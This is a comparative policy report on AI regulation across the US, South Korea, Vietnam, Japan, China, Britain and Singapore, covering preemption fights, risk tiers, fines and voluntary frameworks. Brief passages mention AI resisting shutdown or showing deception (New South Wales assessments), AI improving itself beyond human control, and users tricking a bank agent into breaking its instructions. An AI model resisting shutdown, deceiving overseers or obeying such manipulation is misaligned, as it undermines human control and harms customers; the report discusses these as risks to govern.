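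President Trump then tried to act without Congress through an executive order in December 2025. It told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for legislation under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times's *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. An executive order can lead to lawsuits against states and the loss of some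 grants, but it can't repeal SB 53.

The most serious proposal in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, but not its use. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Those penalties would have made the federal rules stricter in some respects than the state laws they displaced.

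The later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If "new" means passed after the federal law, both acts would stay in force, but California couldn't adopt most of its panel's recommendations. In November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would keep any state law that protects people better than the federal one.

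*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate in which Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, responded to the idea of a three-year freeze by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers's objection applies better to laws on AI's uses, which affect many more businesses, than to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which exempt smaller companies from their heaviest duties and now closely resemble each other.

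Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, which makes a broad federal override of state laws less likely. Court rulings may affect those laws sooner. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is arguing in court that a different California law, on disclosing training data, violates free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' fears that an appeal ruling could undermine transparency laws generally. SB 53 would be especially vulnerable because most of its duties require companies to publish something.

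## South Korea, Vietnam and Japan: three AI laws of different force

South Korea, Vietnam and Japan each passed a national AI law between December 2024 and December 2025, which the US Congress has not done. The three laws make very different demands on companies. South Korea's imposes many duties but small fines. Vietnam's can keep a product off the market until its maker shows that the product meets the rules. Japan's places nearly all of its duties on the government.

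### What South Korea's act requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, supports the AI industry and sets rules for companies. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, describes the rules as a milder version of the EU's AI Act. Park, a law professor, sits on the presidential AI council and helped shape its proposals to amend the act. Lawmakers knew the text was unfinished. The chair of the committee that cleared it in December 2024 wanted to go ahead "with the passenger doors open" and fix it later.

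The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET translation, 2025) defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights and that operate in one of ten areas: energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear safety, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, transport, public services, the assessment of schoolchildren, and decisions such as hiring and lending that affect a person's rights. The government can add areas by decree. Unlike the EU, South Korea bans no uses outright.

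A company works out for itself whether its product qualifies, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT if it is unsure. A company with a high-impact product must:

- write and follow a risk-management plan;
- plan how to explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and its training data, as far as is technically feasible;
- write and follow a plan to protect users;
- put people in charge of overseeing the system;
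- keep documents that prove it has done all this.

It must also "endeavor" to assess the product's effect on basic rights, but the ministry can't punish a company that skips this. Companies still have an incentive to do the assessment because public bodies must give priority to products that have had one.

The ministry then narrowed the category in a guideline it published on the day the act took effect. According to Park's summary, the guideline includes only "fully automated" hiring, healthcare in which medical staff can't actively intervene, and cars that drive themselves at Level 4 or above, where no human has to be ready to take over. The ministry said few existing products apart from such cars would qualify. The statute lists hiring without requiring it to be fully automated, so a company that read only the statute would overestimate its duties.

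The duties on generative AI affect many more companies. A provider must tell users in advance that a service runs on generative AI and must mark its output. Inside the service, a logo or a line of text on the screen is enough. Content that users can download or share needs either a visible or audible watermark, or a machine-readable one plus at least one visible or audible notice. Realistic artificial sound, images and video need a mark that people can recognise for themselves, though creators of artistic works can place it where it doesn't spoil the work. These duties apply to the company that runs the tool, not to its users, who make most deepfakes, as Park points out, and who can often crop out a visible mark.

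Safety duties apply to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and serious harm. The computation threshold is almost the same as in California and New York. The developer has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the ministry. The relevant article doesn't require the developer to publish anything, whereas California's law relies mainly on publication. When Park was writing in early 2026, no Korean model had reached the threshold, and only a few American ones probably had. One estimate put xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 operations. Park wants the ministry to reconsider the threshold because it doesn't count the computation models use while answering, which now also adds to their ability.

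### Fines and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three breaches that can lead to a fine: failing to notify users in advance, failing to appoint a local representative, and ignoring a corrective order from the ministry. A company without a risk-management plan can therefore be fined only if it ignores a ministry order to write one.

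This fine adds at most $20,000 to the expected cost of a breach, even if discovery is certain. California's maximum fine is 50 times as large. The ministry can also order a company to suspend its service, which could cost the company far more in lost sales, but the maximum fine for ignoring that order is also $20,000.

In most cases, companies don't yet face even these fines. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, describes a grace period of "at least one year" from January 2026, during which the ministry generally defers investigations and fines unless a case involves serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the ministry's description of the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory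 moratorium".

### South Korea's first year

By September the ministry had received only about ten official requests from companies to find out whether the high-impact rules cover them, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026). Few companies may have been in doubt, or they may have seen little reason to ask during the grace period. Officials were revising the guidelines on high-impact AI, aiming to finish in January 2027 and promising to publish by the middle of that year at the latest. If the ministry ends the grace period before it finishes the revision, companies could face fines under criteria that are about to change.

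Businesses complained mostly about cost and uncertainty. The Asia Business Daily reported warnings of double regulation, a burden on start-ups and an ambiguous definition of high-impact AI in *AI Basic Act to Take Effect in 2 Days*. ITIF, an American technology think tank, objected in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) to "blunt regulatory triggers", including the revenue and user thresholds at which foreign companies need a Korean representative.

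In October 2026 a national business federation asked for 19 changes, objecting that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as services for customers, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026). Park says the ministry's guideline already excludes companies that use AI internally to develop their own products. But guidelines don't bind the courts, so a company that relies on them takes some risk.

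Amazon Web Services' head of AI policy for the region was more positive, calling a first year of guidance before enforcement "the right order" (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). A large cloud company has an obvious interest in late enforcement, but the EU's trouble with its delayed standards gives the argument some support.

Civil society groups thought the act was too weak. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and several others had campaigned for bans like the EU's. The day after the act took effect, they published a statement accusing it of ignoring citizens' safety and human rights. The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, had opposed calls to postpone the rules.

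Campaigners and Park, who generally prefers rules for particular sectors, both object that the act's main protections are for "users". The ministry counts a hospital that buys a diagnostic system as the user and the patient as only an "affected person", so the maker's legal duties to explain the system and protect people are owed to the hospital. The ministry chose this interpretation to spare ordinary businesses that use AI from regulation. Its guideline recommends that makers consider affected people too, but Park doubts that the statute provides any basis for this. The presidential council has asked the ministry to amend the act to protect affected people.

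According to 김 (2026) in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, the lawyer Kang Ji-won also said in November that the law lacks adequate procedures for deciding who is responsible and compensating the victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

Members of parliament introduced nine bills to amend the act between late June and early August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would add task allocation and personnel decisions to the high-impact list. Another would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from labelling.

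Two amendments that have advanced further mainly promote AI. One, in force since July, directs public bodies to consider AI products first when buying and provides support for people who struggle to use AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). The other will require government-funded projects to share their training data from April 2027, according to Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026).

Members of South Korea's current parliament, which first met in 2024, had introduced 477 bills that mention AI by 19 October, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous four-year term. OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에* (2026) reports that the presidential council responded in November with a framework that gives priority to amending the Basic Act or existing laws over writing new ones.

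### Vietnam's three tiers

Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (National Assembly of Vietnam, 2025) took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts systems by the harm they could do and has no compute threshold.

| Tier | Systems | What the provider does before use | Official checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Could significantly damage life, health, rights, public interests or national security | Classifies the system, keeps a file, notifies the ministry and completes a conformity assessment | Periodic inspections, and others when there are signs of a breach |
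| Medium risk | Could confuse, influence or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI or its output | Classifies the system, keeps a file and notifies the ministry | Reports, sample tests or independent assessments |
| Low risk | Everything else | Classifies the system | After incidents or complaints, or when safety requires it |

The provider, the company that offers the system under its own name, classifies it and can ask the Ministry of Science and Technology for guidance if it can't determine the tier. A business that uses the system can rely on the provider's classification unless it changes the system in a way that creates new or higher risks. If inspectors find that a classification is wrong or dishonest, the authorities can order a new one or suspend the system.

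The medium tier probably includes many chatbots, since people can mistake them for humans. Their providers must register them with the ministry through an online portal, which the EU doesn't require for ordinary chatbots.

A conformity assessment checks whether a high-risk system meets the law's requirements on risk management, data quality, records and human oversight. The prime minister lists the systems that need certification by an outside body, and providers of other high-risk systems can assess themselves. Either way, the assessment is a condition of using the system, which gives Vietnam a power that South Korea's act lacks. That power depends on the list, which the government had not published by March 2026, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing.

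Vietnam divides the labelling duties between the company that makes a system and the business that uses it. Providers must design systems so that people know when they are dealing with AI, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated audio, images and video. Businesses that use the systems must tell the public that realistic content, including text, was made with AI if it could mislead people about events or individuals. They must also label imitations of real people's faces and voices.

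After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Users must also report the incident. An incident that is only likely to cause significant damage also counts as serious, so these duties can begin before any harm occurs. California's definition mostly requires actual harm.

The law also bans conduct such as using AI to exploit children or people with disabilities, or to create fake content that could seriously endanger national security or social order. That last phrase is broad enough to cover political content as well as fraud.

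Vietnam's law is strictest on compensation. If a high-risk system harms someone, the business using it must pay even if everyone followed the rules, unless the victim intentionally caused the damage or it resulted from an emergency or an event beyond anyone's control. The business can recover the money from the provider only if the two have agreed to this. VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework* reports the science minister's principle that humans must keep ultimate responsibility in critical social matters. The compensation rule follows that principle and gives business customers a reason to demand safe products and favourable contracts.

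New systems have had to comply since 1 March 2026. Those already in operation have until 1 March 2027, or 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. They can keep running in the meantime unless the authorities find a risk of serious damage. The statute leaves the size of fines and many details of classification and labelling to government decrees.

### How Japan's act works without penalties

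Most of Japan's AI Promotion Act instructs the government. It creates an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every minister of state belongs to, and which must draft a national plan. The state must also support research, provide shared computing facilities and data, and write guidelines that fit international norms. The act gives companies hardly any duties, so dividing those duties into tiers would serve little purpose.

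Japan's act mainly requires businesses to cooperate with the government's measures, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table*, which compares it with the EU and South Korean laws. The table describes the only sanction as a "name and shame" mechanism. Because there is no legal penalty, the act has to work through the chance of discovery and the loss of reputation. That may be enough for a company whose Japanese customers care about its good name, but it is a weak threat to a company the public has never heard of.

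The act also does little to help officials discover problems. PPC Land notes that they cannot force a company to open its systems or data. They can ask for information, but a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse.

Japan still has binding rules that affect AI. The act mentions crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement as risks, and other Japanese laws deal with those subjects. Park groups Japan with Britain and other countries that adapt existing laws to particular uses of AI. Defenders can argue that this approach avoids South Korea's problem of writing detailed duties before working out whom they protect. But a harm that no existing law covers has no remedy until parliament acts.

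### One hiring tool under three laws

Suppose a foreign company sells software that scores job applicants and uses generative AI to write a short summary of each applicant. It launched the software in September 2026 and has no office in any of the three countries. Its revenue last year was $8 million, all from AI. Employers buy the software, and a recruiter makes the final decision.

In South Korea, the company must appoint a local representative because its AI revenue exceeds 10 billion won (about $6.6 million). It must also tell employers that the tool uses generative AI, and label the summaries. But the tool is not high-impact under the ministry's guideline, because a recruiter makes the decision.

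If the company adds a version that rejects applicants automatically, that version is high-impact, and the company has to write the plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users. But the "user" is the employer, so a rejected applicant can't rely on those duties. The ministry reads the act as imposing no duties on the employer, although Park thinks the wording fits employers better than software makers, and a court might agree. The company also seems able to leave the high-impact category by having a recruiter approve each rejection, even if the recruiter rarely disagrees with the software.

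In Vietnam, the duties depend on the tool's risk tier. The law doesn't mention hiring, but rejecting someone unfairly could significantly damage that person's rights and interests, so the tool is probably high-risk. The company would then have to notify the ministry, complete a conformity assessment before any employer used the tool, and set up a legal contact point in the country. The employer would have to supervise the tool, give applicants general information about how it works, and compensate anyone it harmed. If the company classified the tool as low-risk instead, it would avoid nearly all of its duties until an inspector disputed the classification. The medium tier is a poor fit because applicants don't deal with the software directly.

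Japan's act doesn't currently apply outside the country, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so the company has no duties under it while selling from abroad. A Tokyo subsidiary would have to cooperate with government measures, and officials could criticise it publicly.

| | South Korea | Vietnam | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | High-impact only if fully automated | Probably high-risk; the company decides first | None |
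| Main duties before use | Notify employers; prepare labels for the summaries | If high-risk, notify the ministry and complete a conformity assessment | None |
| Local presence | Representative | If high-risk, a contact point; a representative or office if outside certification is compulsory | None |
| What a rejected applicant gains | No direct protection | If high-risk, information about the system and compensation for harm | Nothing under the act |
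| Cost of a breach | Up to 30 million won, generally deferred during the grace period | Possible suspension; fines left to a decree | None from abroad; bad publicity for a subsidiary |

All three countries have AI laws, but only Vietnam's could require this company to assess its tool before selling it. South Korea's law places some obligations on the company, mostly for the benefit of its customers. If the Korean parliament adopted the presidential council's proposal, applicants would gain protection from the automated version of the tool, a change that a count of countries with AI laws would not show.

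## How far binding AI rules have spread

The EU, South Korea, Japan and Vietnam had no general AI laws in 2023, and all four had one in force by March 2026. This supports the claim that governments are moving from voluntary promises to binding rules. But counting laws gives Japan's act, which has no penalties, the same weight as the EU's. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore compare each government's whole set of laws, institutions and guidance, since looking only at the best-known document can miss both strengths and gaps.

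### What a count of provisions found

Schwab and colleagues counted smaller units in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier model developer but matter as markets or rule-makers: Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Chile, the EU, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official texts for rules on general-purpose AI, including narrower classes such as generative AI. They normally recorded each relevant section of a document as one provision, and noted whether it belonged to a binding law, guidance, a strategy or a bill. An AI model proposed much of the coding, and a researcher checked every record against the original text. The search covered four areas:

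- assessing risks that could disrupt a whole sector or cause serious harm;
- evaluating models and verifying claims about them;
- banning certain uses or abilities, and detecting breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

It found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, or fifteen if the EU law that applies in Germany is not counted. But only 85 provisions (22%) are in binding law, and more than half of these are in the EU (26) and Brazil (18). Ten jurisdictions have no binding national provisions, although EU law applies directly in two of them, France and Germany.

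The figure of sixteen overstates how active governments are. It includes Chile, whose only relevant document is a bill, and Kenya, which covers all four areas but has no binding rules. South Africa has no provisions and withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026.

### Why many provisions create few duties

The figures for evaluation show where the duties disappear.

| Provisions on evaluation and verification | Number |
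|---|---|
| All | 136 |
| In binding law | 6 |
| In binding law, and requiring a test or check | 4 |
| In binding law, and requiring a model's developer to do it | 2 |

The 130 provisions outside binding law come from guidance, strategies and unpassed bills. Some only promise new institutions. Canada's 2026 strategy, for example, commits the government to expanding its AI safety institute but doesn't require developers to submit models to it.

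Two of the six binding provisions set up evaluation bodies but don't require any test. Of the remaining four, one requires Brazil's courts to have assessments of their own AI audited, and another makes the European Commission responsible for checking certain systems built on general-purpose models. The last two are Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act.

The Korean article doesn't fit Schwab and colleagues' finding that only the EU binds developers to evaluation, but its wording may explain the inconsistency. Companies need only make an effort to have high-impact systems verified or certified beforehand, so a company that ends up without that verification or certification has hardly broken a rule.

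Most of the documents that call for tests name a type of test, such as red-teaming, without giving a benchmark or a threshold for failure. Only two, the EU's code of practice and a British policy paper, mention testing how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, which is the most direct test of whether a model helps someone build a weapon. In 90 of the 136 provisions, companies or agencies can check their own systems.

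A duty to report incidents needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Schwab and colleagues found 27 reporting provisions, 19 of which state no consequence. Only three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third gives Brazil's courts 72 hours to report problems with their generative AI. Outside the EU, no provider in the sample has a binding duty to report serious incidents.

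Bans are more often binding. Of the 127 in the sample, 90 cover a use of AI, such as manipulating people or producing sexual images of children. About half of these are binding, compared with a fifth of the 24 bans on what a system is able to do. Governments can often ban a use by adding AI to a criminal or child-protection law that already identifies the offender and the enforcer, but they have no such law to extend to a dangerous ability. The sample has only one ban on AI that helps people acquire biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on AI able to carry out cyberattacks.

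Companies also face pressure from rules that aren't legally binding. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that firms understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". A bank in the UAE that ignores the central bank's non-binding AI guidance risks its licence. In Chile, another expert said, a recommendation from the consumer agency led shopping websites to identify their chatbots as AI. These methods work because the authority already has some power over the firm, but a financial supervisor has little power over a foreign laboratory that trains the model a bank uses.

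### What the sample leaves out

Schwab and colleagues deliberately left out the United States and China, and their sample doesn't include Vietnam either. They also excluded military and national security rules, court judgments, companies' voluntary commitments, and laws on AI in general that don't address the particular risks of general-purpose models. A strict law on biased hiring software could therefore be left out.

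The selection was not random, so the 22% can't be generalized to the whole world. As Schwab and colleagues acknowledge, the four areas also derive partly from EU law, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. Most importantly, the count describes a single date, so it can't show whether the binding share is rising.

### Guidance in Asia and ambitious bills elsewhere

Japan, Singapore and India rely mainly on guidance and on tests that the government runs or publishes. None of Japan's 25 provisions in the sample is binding, although suppliers of generative AI to the government must meet its testing requirements to win contracts. India's 20 provisions come from nine documents, and only one of the documents is binding. It contains rules from February 2026 for online platforms, which can lose their legal protection from liability for users' content if they don't comply.

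India also argues for leaving out penalties. Its 2025 guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents where reporting carries no threat of punishment, and a central bank committee recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" for financial firms. Companies may disclose more when disclosure can't hurt them, but they also face no penalty for staying silent.

Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria are among the most demanding in the sample. All four would require providers to assess serious risks and evaluate their systems.

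| Bill | What else it contains | Status on 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Bill 2338 of 2023 | Providers must report serious incidents, by a deadline that sector authorities would set | In committee, more than three years after its introduction |
| Chile, AI bill of 2024 | Testing duties for businesses that use AI, and outright bans | In committee, without the support of the government that took office in March 2026 |
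| Kenya, Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 | An AI commissioner with enforcement powers, and accredited auditors | In committee |
| Nigeria, Digital Economy Bill 2025 | Accredited auditors, and a yearly ministerial report on compliance | In committee |

Chile's bill is the least likely to pass. The government's revised text was closely modelled on the EU's AI Act, and one expert recalled that academics, businesses and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. Two experts expected it to go no further in its current form.

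Brazil depends less on its AI bill because it already has binding rules on AI in courts and elections, and its criminal law also addresses AI. However, the electoral rules apply to people who distribute synthetic campaign material, not to the company whose model produced it.

Schwab and colleagues notice that countries with larger AI industries tend to prefer voluntary rules, while three of these four rank in the lower half of their index of national weight. They leave open whether the two are connected. One possible reason is that a country with few AI companies has less to lose from strict rules. Another is that drafting a bill is much easier than passing and enforcing it.

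### China's binding rules

China has no single AI law, but it has made companies that offer AI to the public follow binding rules since before the EU's AI Act existed. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. According to Chee, the Cyberspace Administration of China is the main regulator, and the various regulations require companies to:

- register a service before its public launch if regulators think it can shape public opinion or mobilise society;
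- obtain training data legally, respect intellectual property, and get people's consent before training on their personal information;
- label AI-generated content clearly;
- prevent their services from generating prohibited content, which includes threats to national security, ethnic discrimination, terrorism, pornography, violence, and fake or harmful information.

Companies that offer AI companions must remind users that the bot isn't a person and make them take breaks. They must also check users' ages, limit how long minors can use the service, and keep minors out of intimate virtual relationships.

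The registration rule is an unusual tier because it depends on a service's political and social influence rather than on computing power or uses such as hiring. It gives officials a say before launch, which officials in California and the EU do not have over an ordinary chatbot. But the content rules protect the state as well as users, and a phrase like "harmful information" gives regulators wide discretion over speech.

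China's example is therefore evidence that binding rules have spread, but not that governments have converged on one model. Chinese companies' commitments on catastrophic risks are still voluntary.

### Australia and Canada drop their proposals

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a larger bill on privacy. It would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of high-impact AI systems, with penalties for breaches. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament suspended.

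Canada now relies on its voluntary code for generative AI and an institute that studies advanced models. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues not to expect a general AI law, because the government's priority is turning research into business. The expert also said the code has little influence, since major frontier developers haven't signed it.

In September 2024, Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the proposal in favour of existing laws and a new AI safety institute, which has no enforcement powers.

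Australia has 45 provisions in the sample, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but the number of provisions is a poor measure of their force. Australia's binding provisions apply only in particular sectors. For example, an online safety standard covers suppliers of internet services. The state of New South Wales goes further within its own government, where agencies must use a framework to assess whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception.

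### Britain's unsettled debate

Britain has no dedicated AI law and no single AI regulator. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Schwab and colleagues count 12 binding provisions, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. None places a duty on providers of general-purpose models.

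The UK government had promised an AI bill, but the consultation was already late when a witness discussed the bill in evidence published by Parliament. The witness quoted its intended scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's" and expected it to be too narrow to cover systems such as ChatGPT.

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members from both houses, called for a broader law. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it objects that developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, which are often less powerful and less able to spot a risk. The committee wants a tiered law and a new regulator with power to punish breaches. Low-risk systems would have few duties, some high-risk systems would need approval in advance, and certain uses would be illegal, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe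 human rights risks posed by AI* (2026). The proposed bans cover subliminal techniques and inferring people's emotions, and a public consultation would settle the details.

Not everyone agrees that the current system is failing. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, doubt that a single regulator could know enough about every industry, from healthcare to legal services. Their objection is weaker for frontier models than for AI's uses, because no existing regulator specialises in frontier models either.

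A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concentrated on frontier models. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including no statutory access to models, no compulsory incident reports and no power to halt a release. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session. Under its proposals, a new regulator could pause risky training, prohibit a model's deployment or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and AISI would advise them without becoming a regulator.

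More than 70 UK MPs and peers have backed a ban on developing superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. The same article reports that OpenAI favours compulsory safety rules for frontier companies.

The government had until 14 November to answer the human rights committee. TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reports that the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, has accused ministers of a wait-and-see approach. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human control. He called for an international agreement that would include prompt incident reports and independent checks on developers, neither of which British law requires. At home, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing.

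Ludlam and colleagues note that a new law would take time to draft and could not deal with immediate risks. The drafting time is also a reason to start early. The statement in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* doesn't mention an AI bill, but it does promise to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, under which essential services, data centres and some IT providers would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would mostly bind the organisations that AI agents might attack, not the companies that build the agents.

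### Which duties are spreading

Whether there is an international shift depends on the duty.

| Duty | Where it is binding | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing AI or labelling its output | China, the EU, South Korea, Vietnam | Spreading |
| Avoiding banned uses or content | Brazil, Britain, China, the EU, Peru, Taiwan, Vietnam | Spreading, often through older laws |
| Assessing the severe risks of the most capable models | California, the EU, South Korea; New York from 2027 | Spreading slowly |
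| Reporting serious incidents caused by AI | California, the EU, Vietnam; New York from 2027 | Spreading slowly |
| Managing risk in uses such as hiring and credit | Vietnam, and South Korea in a narrow form; the EU from December 2027 | Uneven, with delays and retreats |
| Submitting a frontier model to outside testers before release | No statute; the EU's code asks it of signatories, with exceptions | Not spreading as law |

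Labels are cheap to add and easy to check, and a country can require them of any service its people use. Duties for high-risk uses affect many more businesses and have met the most resistance. The EU postponed its version, Colorado narrowed its law, and Canada and Australia abandoned theirs before passing anything.

Compulsory outside testing raises a harder problem, because most governments would have to impose it on companies in another country. Anton Leicht, who also doubts that the EU can enforce its rules, thinks middle powers were never likely to constrain frontier developers through domestic law and should concentrate on how people use AI, as most of their existing rules already do. But a country that regulates only use cannot act until a dangerous model is on its market, and can do little if someone abroad uses a model against it.

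Schwab and colleagues suggest that governments could attach legal consequences to the findings of the institutes they have already built, without waiting for an international agreement on which abilities to ban. A government could refuse to buy a model that failed, or keep it off the domestic market. How much this mattered to a developer would depend on the size of that market.

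## Singapore's voluntary frameworks and testing tools

Singapore has spent seven years building guidance and testing tools for AI, nearly all of them voluntary. Most come from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, or from its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. A company that ignores them breaks no AI law, but it must still obey the general and sector laws that cover its business.

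| Date | Document or tool | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, revised 2020 | Model AI Governance Framework | Companies using traditional AI, such as credit-scoring models |
| 2022, extended 2025 | AI Verify | Companies that want to test their own systems |
| 2024 | Framework for generative AI | Developers, businesses and policymakers |
| 2024 | Project Moonshot | Teams building on large language models |
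| January 2026, revised May | Framework for AI agents | Organisations that deploy agents |
| January 2026 | Starter kit for testing applications built on language models | Companies with chatbots and similar products |
| July 2026 | Transparency guidelines for chatbots | Organisations that offer chatbots to the public |
| October 2026 | Starter kit for testing agents, and accreditation of testers | Companies with agents, and the firms that test AI |

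### Three model frameworks

Singapore published its first framework in 2019 and updated it in 2020, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of a new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework is about a company's internal management, and covers who is responsible for an AI system, how much say a human should have in its decisions, how to look after the data and the model, and what to tell the people affected. The more likely and severe the possible harm, the more closely a human should be involved.

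Generative AI raised questions that a company using someone else's model couldn't settle alone, so the 2024 framework covers the whole chain from model developer to user. Its nine dimensions are accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing, security, the origin of content, safety research, and AI for the public good. Several of these, such as safety research, are tasks for governments and laboratories more than for ordinary businesses.

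IMDA's third framework, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), again addresses individual organisations. IMDA released it in January and followed it on 20 May with version 1.5, which has more than ten case studies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

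### A bank's agent under the four parts

Suppose a bank wants an agent that answers customers' questions and carries out simple requests on their accounts. The figures are hypothetical, but the steps come from the agent framework.

**Assess and limit the risks.** The bank first considers how much damage the agent could do and how likely that is. The damage depends on whether the agent handles sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. The likelihood rises with the agent's freedom, the complexity of its task and its exposure to untrusted material. This agent handles financial data, and some people who write to it will try to trick it into breaking its instructions.

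IMDA's main remedy is to restrict what the agent can access. The agent should have only the tools and data it needs, and a customer shouldn't be able to give it more authority than the customer has, so it can't open anyone else's account. It should also have its own identity, so that the bank can trace which agent did what and on whose behalf. The bank also needs a way to take the agent offline.

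The bank can then decide how freely the agent may act on each type of request. Dayos, an automation company in one of the new case studies, does this with three tiers for its IT helpdesk, according to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. Its agent resets passwords alone, needs approval for moderately serious fixes, and can't change permissions at all. A bank could apply the same idea like this:

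| Customer's request | What could go wrong | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a fee | A wrong answer, which staff can correct | Answer alone; staff audit a sample |
| Freeze a lost card | Inconvenience until the customer unfreezes it | Act alone; staff audit a sample |
| Change the registered phone number | A fraudster takes over the account | Prepare the change for an employee to approve |
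| Send money to a new payee | The bank can't get the money back | Nothing; an employee takes over |

**Humans should be accountable.** Senior managers decide what the agent is for, a product team builds and monitors it, and a security team attacks it to find weaknesses. If the bank buys the agent from a supplier, the contract should cover security, performance and data protection. If the contract leaves gaps, the bank should reconsider whether it can accept the risk.

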